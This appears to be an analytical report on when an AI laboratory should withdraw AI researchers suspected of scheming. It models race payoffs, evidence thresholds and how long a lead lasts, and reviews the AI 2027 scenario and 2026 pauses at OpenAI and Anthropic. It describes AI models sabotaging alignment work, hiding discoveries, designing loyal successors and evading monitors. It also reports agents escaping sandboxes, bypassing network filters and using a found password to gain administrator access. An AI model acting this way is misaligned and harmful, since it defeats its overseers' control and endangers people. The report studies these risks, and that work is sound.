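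If you withdraw and the rival rushes, you have a 40% chance of surviving in a world worth 0.5, so withdrawal is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the rival also slows down, you have a 90% chance of surviving in a world worth 0.75, so withdrawal is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. Carrying on and winning at Carlsmith's 50% risk is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in either case.

| | The rival rushes | The rival slows down |
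|---|---|---|
| You carry on and win | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| You withdraw | 0.2 | 0.675 |

Suppose you find evidence against your AI researchers that raises your estimate of the risk of carrying on above 50%, to p. Carrying on is then worth 1 − p, so withdrawing is better when 1 − p is less than the figure in the bottom row. That requires p to be above 80% if the rival is rushing, but only above 32.5% if the rival is slowing down too. The same evidence could therefore justify withdrawing if the rival is slowing down and fall far short if it is rushing.

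When the rival is rushing, a laboratory's chance of winning makes no difference to these bars. If it carries on and loses, the outcome is the same as if it had withdrawn, so the choice depends only on what happens if it wins. A laboratory therefore can't justify carrying on at 85% by saying that it would probably lose the race anyway.

The answer depends a great deal on how bad you think a rival's victory would be. If a rival's good outcome is worth v, and a shared one is worth the midpoint of v and 1, the bar is 1 − 0.4v when the rival rushes and 1 − 0.45(1 + v) when it slows down.

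| Value of a rival's good outcome (v) | Risk needed to withdraw if the rival rushes | Risk needed to withdraw if the rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 90% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 32.5% |
| 0.75 | 70% | 21% |
| 1 | 60% | 10% |

The bottom row describes a laboratory that doesn't care who wins, as long as people survive. If its rival is rushing, it withdraws as soon as its own AI looks more dangerous than the rival's, which happens at 60%. In every other row, the laboratory would accept a higher risk of extinction to win. With v at 0.5, it would carry on at 79%, although the rival's victory would be 19 percentage points less likely to kill everyone. This should trouble a laboratory that says it must stay ahead for the sake of safety.

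In the top row, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. If you regard a rival's victory as no better than extinction, then at Carlsmith's 50% risk you should carry on even when the rival slows down, because 50% is below the bar of 55%. At that risk, the game becomes a stag hunt only when v rises to about 0.11. So a laboratory that convinces itself a rival's victory would be almost as bad as extinction no longer faces a stag hunt. A v that low is hard to take seriously between two American companies, though some people would defend it between the United States and China.

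The comparison so far assumes that only the winner's AI could cause extinction. Suppose instead that if both sides rush, either AI could cause it, and the two risks are independent. The chance of surviving both is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Even if you are sure to win, carrying on is worth at most 0.2, which is no better than withdrawing. If you have any doubt about winning, withdrawing is better, even against a rival that rushes. Carlsmith mentions that holding back can be the only rational choice for both sides if a second reckless project adds enough risk of its own.

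However, evidence that a laboratory's AI is untrustworthy often also counts against its rival's AI. If the two companies use similar methods and the laboratory's have produced a schemer, the rival's may have too. Suppose the evidence also raises the risk from a rival's victory from 60% to 80%. Withdrawal is then worth only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the bar rises from 80% to 90%, even as the laboratory has more reason to fear its own AI.

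The table is useful for showing which disagreements matter. Two managers who fully agree about the evidence against their AI may still vote differently because one of them expects the rival to slow down, or would mind less if the rival won. But a laboratory shouldn't use the table to look up its decision, because nobody can estimate these risks to within ten percentage points, and probably not to within thirty.

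### How strong the evidence has to be

A safety team that sees a suspicious test result has to judge how likely it is that the AI is scheming, because it doesn't observe the risk of extinction directly. To continue the illustration, suppose that carrying on leads to extinction 90% of the time if the AI is scheming and 20% of the time if it isn't. Carrying on is worth 0.1 with a scheming AI and 0.8 with an honest one. In a false alarm, the laboratory withdraws even though the AI is honest, and loses 0.8 minus the value of withdrawing. If it misses a warning and carries on with a scheming AI, it loses the value of withdrawing minus 0.1.

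| | The rival rushes | The rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.8 − 0.675 = 0.125 |
| Cost of a missed warning | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.675 − 0.1 = 0.575 |
| Chance of scheming needed to withdraw | 86% | 18% |

When the rival is rushing, a false alarm does six times as much harm as a missed warning, because a laboratory that misses the warning was already facing a poor outcome. When the rival slows down too, a missed warning does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm.

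Suppose a safety team starts with a 10% suspicion that its AI is scheming, and has a test that flags 80% of schemers but also 20% of honest AIs. Of every 100 such AIs, the test would flag 8 schemers and 18 honest ones, so a single alarm raises the suspicion to 31%. That is enough to withdraw if the rival is slowing down. If the rival is rushing, the team needs three alarms from independent tests. The second would raise the suspicion to 64% and the third to 88%.

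Three independent alarms may never come. Tests often share a weakness, so a second alarm adds less evidence than it seems to. A scheming AI also has a strong reason to prevent the third, and the longer it keeps its access, the more chances it has to do so. Pressure from a rival therefore increases the evidence a laboratory needs while leaving it less able to wait for that evidence.

### The vote in *AI 2027*

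The best-known account of such a decision is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes in detail how AI might develop, with two endings that branch from one decision. It is a forecast by people who work on these problems professionally, not evidence of what would happen. It is useful because it had to specify details that arguments for and against withdrawal usually leave vague, such as the size of the lead and where help would come from.

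By September 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain, a leading American company, does its research with Agent-4, an AI that is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed and makes a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. Agent-4 also handles the company's cybersecurity. The main Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind.

One warning is that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, almost as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage those tasks. Probes for particular thoughts inside the model also keep detecting thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes when Agent-4 has no reason to be thinking about either. The alignment team has fairly clear evidence, from models it deliberately misaligned, that its methods would fail to catch or remove scheming. But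 the probes are prone to false positives, and none of this proves that Agent-4 is scheming. Some staff also argue that even a misaligned Agent-4 couldn't do much harm while an older model, Agent-3, monitors it.

The safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4, go back to Agent-3, and have Agent-3 design a successor that people can understand, even if the successor is less capable. Opponents reply that this would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive offers a compromise of extra safety training and better monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full speed. After someone leaks the safety team's memo to the press, the decision goes to a committee of company and government representatives.

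In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down. The evidence and the size of the lead are the same in both, but two members vote differently. Such a close vote seems realistic. By the illustrative figures above, the warnings would easily justify withdrawal if DeepCent were slowing down, but might not if it weren't.

In the race ending, Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. OpenBrain's lead grows to three months, and China, now afraid of both America and misaligned AI, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees with them. The committee had earlier treated DeepCent's pursuit as the reason not to stop, because a two-month lead was too small to risk. Now that a treaty could end the pursuit, the company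 still carries on because it considers its lead too valuable to give up, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain loses its lead after withdrawing Agent-4. Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70 times, while its more transparent replacement, Safer-1, can barely speed it up 20 times. By December, the AIs of OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, are about equally capable. OpenBrain is ahead again by February because the government intervenes. The President uses the Defense Production Act, an American law that gives him powers over private industry, to shut down the projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. American cyberattacks also slow the Chinese project by 40%.

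OpenBrain is also lucky in its research, and has an aligned and transparent AI by January, about three months after the vote. The AI Futures Project calls the technical assumptions optimistic and says it doesn't recommend many of the choices in this ending, though it thinks slowing down was the better vote.

So neither ending describes what a real laboratory might fear most, which is withdrawing, getting no help and losing. In the race ending OpenBrain never withdraws, and in the slowdown ending the government compensates it for withdrawing by giving it its domestic rivals' computers. A laboratory with several strong domestic rivals could hardly count on receiving theirs. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) drops the assumption of a single dominant company and puts two strong competitors only one month behind OpenBrain. It also questions whether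 Agent-4 would accept being shut down. By July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group was recommending a much broader measure than one company's withdrawal, which was to delay superintelligence until 2040.

### Explaining away the warning signs

When withdrawing its AI researchers would put a laboratory far behind its rivals, its managers may have good reasons to carry on despite a warning. But they would then have to say something like, "There is a one in three chance that our AI is working against us, and we are going to keep using it because the alternative is worse." Few managers could say this to their staff or to a government, and many would find it hard to admit to themselves. Deciding that the warning was probably a mistake is much easier. The prospect of falling behind should affect only how much evidence they require before withdrawing the AI, but it then starts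 to affect how they interpret the evidence.

The race ending of *AI 2027* shows how this could happen without anyone lying. OpenBrain's leaders change the document that sets out how Agent-4 should behave, retrain Agent-4 a little with a new technique, and see the warning signs disappear. They are "all-too-easily convinced" that they have dealt with the risk. But retraining an AI until a test stops flagging it may only teach the AI to pass the test, which would leave the company with the same problem and one fewer way to detect it.

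DeepCent makes the same mistake while trailing its rival. It learns what happened with Agent-4 and suspects its own model, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. It needs an alignment method that is quick and doesn't reduce performance. Hundreds of experts claim to have one, and the Chinese government chooses a method that sounds right to everyone in the room. If this is realistic, a laboratory that publishes a warning may convince its rivals of the danger without changing what they do.

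Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Anthropic would notice that it couldn't, or why it would then stop. His doubt seems justified even if Amodei is sincere, because the promise depends on a change of belief, and competition gives the company a strong motive to keep believing that it can build AI safely. Pachocki's public statement shows that this motive can be resisted, though he was describing the whole industry, which is easier than saying that one's own newest model can't be trusted.

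Acting on every alarm has its own risks. Carlsmith warns that badly judged restraint can cause a backlash without making anyone safer. People also learn to ignore alarms after repeated false ones. In *AI 2027*, companies already had AI lie detectors before the crisis but disregarded them because they gave so many false positives. If a safety team persuades its company to lose three months over a false alarm, the company may not listen to it again.

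A laboratory can reduce this problem by starting with a less drastic response than a full withdrawal. In the slowdown ending, the committee first cuts off the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies coordinate. OpenBrain then brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies about their past work. The copies contradict one another, and it emerges that Agent-4 had been hiding discoveries about how to read an AI's thoughts. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down only after these findings.

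A laboratory needs much weaker evidence to start an investigation like this than to give up the AI for good, since it can resume using the AI if it finds nothing. But if the investigation meant doing without the AI researchers for six weeks, the laboratory would fall about three weeks behind at a speed ratio of 1.9. At the scenario's ratio of 3.5, it would fall just over a month behind, which is half of OpenBrain's lead.

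## How long can one laboratory afford to withdraw on its own?

A laboratory that is two months ahead of its rivals can lose one month to an investigation and still be in front, while one that is level with them falls behind on the first day. Carlsmith calls the first case "burning a lead", which means slowing down alone with enough of a lead to avoid falling behind. The second is "dropping out of the race", which means slowing down or stopping even though the laboratory will fall behind.

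A single cautious company can do both without a law, a treaty or its rivals' consent. Both options also carry less risk of concentrating control over AI in one body, which is among Carlsmith's main worries about slowing everyone down together.

A laboratory that burns its lead can still compete afterwards, but it only has as much time as the lead provides. That may not be much if every company is racing, even if each is racing to get a lead it can burn. Dropping out has no time limit. Carlsmith lists several reasons to drop out: the risk of carrying on may be too high, a company may refuse to be the one that destroys humanity even if someone else will, or it may want to act as it hopes others in its position would. Stopping is enough for a company that only wants to avoid being responsible, but it achieves much less for one that wants people to survive, because its rivals are still building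 what it feared.

A laboratory that withdraws while ahead of its rivals uses up its lead. Once the lead runs out, the laboratory is dropping out of the race, whether or not anyone decided that it should. Its managers therefore need to know roughly when that will happen.

### How fast a lead runs out

A lead, L, is the time a rival would need, at its present pace, to reach the laboratory's present capabilities. Suppose that the two work at the same pace until the leader withdraws, which divides its pace by s. Each month the rival now makes a month of progress and the leader makes 1/s of a month. The lead shrinks by the difference, 1 − 1/s, so it lasts

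L / (1 − 1/s)

months. With a lead of three months and an s of 1.9, METR's central estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, the lead shrinks by 0.47 months every month and lasts 6.3 months. With an s of 10 it lasts 3.3 months.

| Speed ratio (s) | A 1-month lead lasts | A 3-month lead lasts | A 9-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 4.3 months | 13 months | 39 months |
| 1.9 | 2.1 months | 6.3 months | 19 months |
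| 3 | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 13.5 months |
| 10 | 1.1 months | 3.3 months | 10 months |

As AI takes over more of the research, s rises and the time before the rival catches up shrinks towards L. It can't fall below L while the rival keeps a steady pace, because the rival needs that long to catch up even with a laboratory that has stopped completely. A company that plans with today's ratio might believe that a three-month lead gives it half a year, but it may have little more than three months by the time it withdraws.

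The amount of research the laboratory can do in that time shrinks much faster. At an s of 1.9, it does in 6.3 months what used to take 3.3 months. At an s of 10, it does in 3.3 months what used to take ten days. This matters a great deal if the laboratory has to retrain and retest its models before it can trust them again, but less if people mainly need time to think, since they think as fast as before.

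The rival may also speed up. If its pace doubles just after the withdrawal because its own AI researchers have improved, the three-month lead lasts two months at an s of 1.9, and the floor falls to six weeks.

### How large the leads are

Amodei estimates that American AI companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that they usually lead Chinese models by no more than six to twelve months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The table's three-month and nine-month columns roughly match these estimates.

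Anthropic's history fits the first. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company held back its Mythos model for four months in 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was defending his company's record, so he had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large, but he still put the lead at only several months.

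The lead that matters depends on which rivals the laboratory fears. If it would not much mind being overtaken by another American company, it can plan on its nine-month lead over China, which lasts 19 months at an s of 1.9. If it thinks its American rivals are reckless, it has about six months.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates a similar lead over China using a different method. It starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by their public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to account for this, which makes the true lead about nine months.

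Unreleased models make the gap between American companies harder to judge, because each laboratory can only guess what its rivals have built internally. A laboratory that compares its own newest internal model with its rivals' newest public ones will overestimate its lead, so it would do better to assume that the lead is shorter than it looks.

It is also unclear how large a lead has to be before anyone will use it to slow down. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible so that they have room to do so. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes hearing much the same from several people on a trip to Washington, none of whom had a clear answer when asked how large a lead would be enough. Qian argues that the worry about losing the lead is partly psychological, since people treat China's electricity supply or its many engineers as signs that it is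 catching up, although neither would make much difference to frontier models during a slowdown.

This seems right, and it applies to companies as well as countries. A company that never says how much of its lead it would give up, and on what evidence, can always find a reason to put off withdrawing until its lead is bigger. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee carries on because a two-month lead seems too small to risk.

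### When followers slow down too

So far the rival has kept its pace whatever the leader does. But followers may depend on the leader for some of their progress. ChinaTalk compares Chinese AI companies to cyclists drafting, or riding close behind the leader where there is less wind. These companies can train their models on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. They can also adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, or wait a few months and buy similar training data for much less. They can read American researchers' blog posts, and spies can steal unpublished information.

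ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't draft. The estimate builds on work by IFP, an American think tank. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead, judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power. IFP thinks distillation closes about half of that gap, though there is little evidence for this. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole closes a little more.

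So if American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy and slow down too. Suppose the follower's pace falls to a fraction r of what it was. The lead then shrinks by r − 1/s each month and lasts L / (r − 1/s) months. With an illustrative r of 0.75, a nine-month lead at an s of 1.9 lasts 40 months instead of 19. At the same s, the follower never catches up if r is 0.53 or less.

Nobody has measured r. It would not drop at once, because a follower can keep learning from existing models for a while. ChinaTalk's own, more cautious conclusion is that restricting American companies' computing power, or their use of AI to automate research, would use up a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it.

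That conclusion applies to American companies slowing down together, and it is little reassurance to a laboratory that withdraws alone. If Anthropic withdraws and OpenAI doesn't, Chinese companies can still benefit from OpenAI's progress. OpenAI would lose one source of ideas, but it has its own computing power, staff and AI researchers, so its r is probably close to 1. The lead over the nearest American rival would then run out about as quickly as the original formula predicts.

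Theft could end a lead much sooner. A rival that steals a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, closes most of the gap in a day. The rival would also have an AI that its developer had stopped trusting, and might not learn why. A laboratory therefore still has to guard its best model after withdrawing it from research.

Followers can also make progress on their own, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that China would push the frontier very far if it caught up. China's shortage of chips supports his view. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese companies are short of researchers too. Qian notes that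 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

The best reason to doubt this is that Chinese companies seem to have copied most in agentic coding, where an AI writes and tests software by itself, and that this is also where they are closest to the United States. According to ChinaTalk, Alibaba ran a campaign in September of 151 million exchanges aimed at software engineering and other long tasks. Because most AI research is software work, a follower that has copied a good enough coding agent can use it for research, and will then depend less on the leader for its next advance.

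American companies are trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards work, they should lengthen the American lead. But the more they prevent copying, the more they weaken the argument from drafting, because a follower that can't copy loses nothing when the leader slows down.

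### How long it takes to trust an AI again

A laboratory's lead over its rivals is long enough if it lasts until the laboratory can trust its AI researchers again. To restore that trust, the laboratory has to find out what went wrong, change the model or the way it trains models, and then get evidence that the change worked. If it suspects scheming, it needs evidence that a scheming model couldn't easily fake.

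Restoring trust need not require a full solution to alignment. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues that developers can catch and fix misalignment even if they can't solve alignment. They would make it a top priority to build and test safeguards that let them correct course, as bumpers keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. If this works, the laboratory might trust its AI researchers again after a few rounds of retraining.

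*Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a crisis in which a company's lead might run out before it fixes the problem. The company redoes a whole stage of training and adds three experimental sets of alignment data, each of which makes the model slightly less capable. The results are inconclusive because the model can tell when it is being tested and could be hiding a subtler problem. Three weeks in, 40% of the company is working on the crisis. Further attempts fail, the lead is down to one month, and everyone is eager to release one of the versions with inconclusive results. A real company in this position would also not know whether another month would be enough, so it could not tell whether the delay was worthwhile.

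Estimates of the time needed range from about a month to many years, partly because they answer different questions. The shortest comes from Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research. He thinks a month of lead could be enough if the AIs at the start aren't scheming and have sound enough judgment to make their successors even more trustworthy. These AIs would work much faster than people, and could gain more time as they went, for example by coordinating with foreign rivals.

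A laboratory that has just withdrawn doesn't have such AIs, or at least no longer believes that it does, so it can't plan on a month of their work. Another estimate from the same essay is more relevant. Greenblatt expects people to need at least a few months to work out how to make deference safe in the first place. After a failed deference they might need less time, because they know one thing that went wrong, or more, because the methods that reassured them last time have turned out to be unreliable. Needing more time seems likelier, at least if the problem was scheming.

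Suppose the laboratory needs three months to restore trust and wants to keep one month of lead for the AIs it will defer to next. At an s of 1.9, three months of withdrawal uses up 1.4 months of lead, so the laboratory needs a lead of 2.4 months. At an s of 10, it needs 3.7 months. A laboratory three months ahead could withdraw for long enough at an s of 1.9 but not at 10. If restoring trust takes six months, it needs 3.8 months of lead even at the lower ratio.

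Greenblatt doubts that anyone will know how much lead the AIs need when the time comes, which would make it hard for a laboratory to decide how much of its lead to use beforehand. It could easily use too much on the withdrawal and have to defer to the AIs again in a hurry. He warns that, as time runs out, deferring may eventually look better than the alternatives even when it is extremely risky.

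Amodei gives a much longer figure in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he writes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. He means extra time for the whole field from a slowdown that companies coordinate, which one laboratory can't provide. If the leader stops for good, a rival three months behind will reach the critical level three months after the leader would have. As long as rivals keep their pace, a lone withdrawal can't delay that moment by more than L, however long it lasts.

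The AI Futures Project thinks that even a year or two is far too little. Lifland writes that, in its view, making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China could provide. This estimates how long it would take to learn to align a superintelligence with high confidence. A laboratory that wants to resume using an AI researcher about as able as human experts has a much easier problem. But if that researcher's job is to help build a superintelligence, the laboratory will soon face the harder problem, with some of its lead already used up.

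Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, arranges these lengths of time by how much political will there is. The last two columns below apply the lead formula to his figures.

| Plan | Where the time comes from | Time available | Withdrawal it could cover at s = 1.9 | Withdrawal it could cover at s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | 10 years | No race to lose while cooperation holds | No race to lose while cooperation holds |
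| B | The American government secures a lead | 1–3 years | 2.1–6.3 years | 1.1–3.3 years |
| C | The leading company spends its own lead | 2–9 months | 4.2–19 months | 2.2–10 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that has little interest | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |

Amodei's year or two falls under Plan B, and the many years that the AI Futures Project wants fall under Plan A. A laboratory acting alone is in Plan C or D. At the top of Plan C's range, it would have time for a long withdrawal and perhaps two attempts at restoring trust. It would have time for one short attempt at the bottom of the range if nothing went wrong.

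Even that is optimistic, because under Plan C the company is already supposed to spend its lead on alignment work and then hand over quickly to AIs, in a way that might be rather makeshift. If it has spent five months of a seven-month lead preparing to defer, it has two months left when it discovers that it deferred to the wrong AI. A company that wants to be able to withdraw has to reserve some of its lead from the start, which leaves less time to make the first deference safe.

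In Plan D the lead hardly matters, because the small team has limited computing power and little support and can't make the company withdraw. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. He still recommends that people concentrate on improving Plans C and D.

### Withdrawing only in part

A laboratory can make its lead last longer by taking back only some of the work from AI, since this lowers s. In the earlier example, AI shortens a 100-day project to 17.5 days by doing 90 days' work 12 times faster. If the laboratory gives up AI completely, s is 5.7 and a three-month lead lasts 3.6 months.

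Now suppose the laboratory returns to supervised use. People can check the AI's work on 60 of the 90 days and have to do the other 30 themselves, and the checking adds 10 days. The project takes 55 days, s is 3.1, and the lead lasts 4.4 months. The gain is disappointing, given that AI still does two-thirds of its former work. The 30 days of manual work take up more than half of the project, so a faster AI would help little.

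Narrowing the scope of deference preserves the lead for much longer in this example. If people take back only five days of work, such as deciding which results to believe and whether the next model is safe to train, the project takes 22 days. Then s is 1.26 and the lead lasts over 14 months.

| What people take back | Length of project | Speed ratio (s) | A 3-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the AI's work | 100 days | 5.7 | 3.6 months |
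| The third they can't check, plus 10 days of checking | 55 days | 3.1 | 4.4 months |
| A few key judgments | 22 days | 1.26 | 14 months |

Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research describes a case where something like the last row could work. If AIs were safe to defer to on everything except strategic decisions, people might make those decisions themselves until later AIs could take over. People could do this without delaying much other work because there are few such decisions. A laboratory whose AI researchers are honest but keep misjudging which problems matter could leave those judgments to people for a year or more.

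But the tasks people can't check are often the ones that matter most. Greenblatt's list of what AIs must do well after deference includes aligning the next generation of AIs and deciding when to make them more capable. He says that making further deference go well is open-ended conceptual work that people can't check effectively. If people take back all of that work, they take back more than five days out of 100. If they take back only the final decision, they will base it on experiments the AI ran and arguments it wrote, so in effect they will still be deferring to it.

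If a laboratory trusts no single AI, one compromise is to have several different AIs check each piece of work. Greenblatt mentions this as a resource-intensive measure, equivalent in effect to having slower AIs. It might still be worthwhile, since even slower AIs can be much faster than people. But it helps only if the AIs have different faults, and models that a laboratory trained in the same way may share a blind spot or a reason to deceive it.

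Partial withdrawal also does little to speed up the decision to end it. AI can help to build and test possible fixes, and people can check much of that work. But when a retrained model passes every test, people have to judge whether it has improved or has only learned to pass, and they can't leave that judgment to the model itself. If they need four months, a laboratory that has withdrawn only partially loses less of its lead in that time, but it still has to wait four months.

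How long a laboratory can withdraw on its own depends on why it lost trust in its AI. The narrowest withdrawal, in which people take back only a few areas of work, would use up only about 25 days of lead over four months. It is safe only if the AI is honest and its faults lie in those areas. A laboratory that suspects scheming can't assume either, so it needs to at least check all of the AI's work. Four months of that would use up 2.7 months of a three-month lead.

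## What happened when laboratories slowed down on their own in 2026?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work without waiting for their rivals, though no company has yet given up months of its lead to withdraw its AI researchers. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that some analysts and experts had said no leading laboratory would slow down if this risked giving its rivals an advantage.

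### What the companies had promised

Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes the company's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary. The original version set out the safeguards that models needed at each level of capability. If Anthropic's models outgrew its safeguards, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful ones, as quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. One longtime critic says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". But from the start, Anthropic reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them.

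Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, made the exception much larger. Anthropic replaced the binding pause with nonbinding roadmaps. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, the exception could easily apply most of the time.

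OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them, according to 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that publishes a podcast on AI risk. This exception doesn't require the competitor to be close behind OpenAI. OpenAI has also promised to respond to unacceptable risks, including by "slowing or stopping our development or deployment" of systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. The exception weakens this promise, because a system that OpenAI would have had to stop may count as sufficiently safeguarded once the requirements are relaxed.

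Both exceptions allow a company to continue, but neither requires it to. In August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", as quoted in *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*.

### OpenAI's pauses

Two events led to OpenAI's first pause. In July its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then found preliminary evidence that its next major model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

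OpenAI described its response to the break-in in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this later stage of training, a model learns from feedback on its attempts. OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It started the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

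Much research continued during the August pause. Some work resumed under new controls, while other work waited for engineers to move it to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

OpenAI also introduced a rule for much smaller pauses. Detectors now examine a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible way to stop people from explaining away a warning, because the default is to pause if they are still unsure. A company could apply the same principle to evidence that its AI researchers were sabotaging their work, though it would need more than 30 minutes to settle that question.

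The second pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The Press Trust of India reported that month that an agent had bypassed a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model after training it, so the pause also affected OpenAI's own use of those models.

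The pause ended on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference 11 days after the pause began, which fits a start on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which is probably a mistake, since OpenAI would then have waited 18 days before pausing.

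OpenAI used part of this time to have teams of AI agents attack its defences. The Tribune reports that the agents escaped from restricted environments, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is reassuring if the agents were trying their best, but a scheming agent would have had good reason not to reveal the best route it found.

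In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had meant to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic paused training in the summer after accidents of its own. During cybersecurity tests with an outside partner, an error left the test environment connected to the internet, and four Anthropic models got into real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An early version of one model, working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system.

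NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes these accidents, drawing on the prospectus Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. Afterwards the company suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which models practise tasks during training. This pause lasted several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

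Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. This was the company's best-known delay, and no accident prompted it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay let Anthropic move more people to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was still not satisfied in January. Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

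Anthropic had probably already told investors about this delay. In its prospectus of 26 October, it said that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to protect the weights and its intellectual property. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) notes that Anthropic didn't say when the delay had happened, which model it affected or whether it had changed the launch schedule.

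Amodei announced the 14-day waiting period on 30 November, in the same essay as the pretraining delay. For two weeks after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work are exempt. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the rule as experimental, and Amodei has said the period may get longer.

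A month earlier, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would bring in independent evaluators but would not slow the frontier on its own. This was slightly too pessimistic, since Anthropic adopted the waiting period without asking any rival to match it. But its 14 days are far fewer than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require of every frontier company. That difference makes sense if Anthropic is willing to accept a short delay alone and a much longer one if its rivals are delayed too.

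### What the pauses cost

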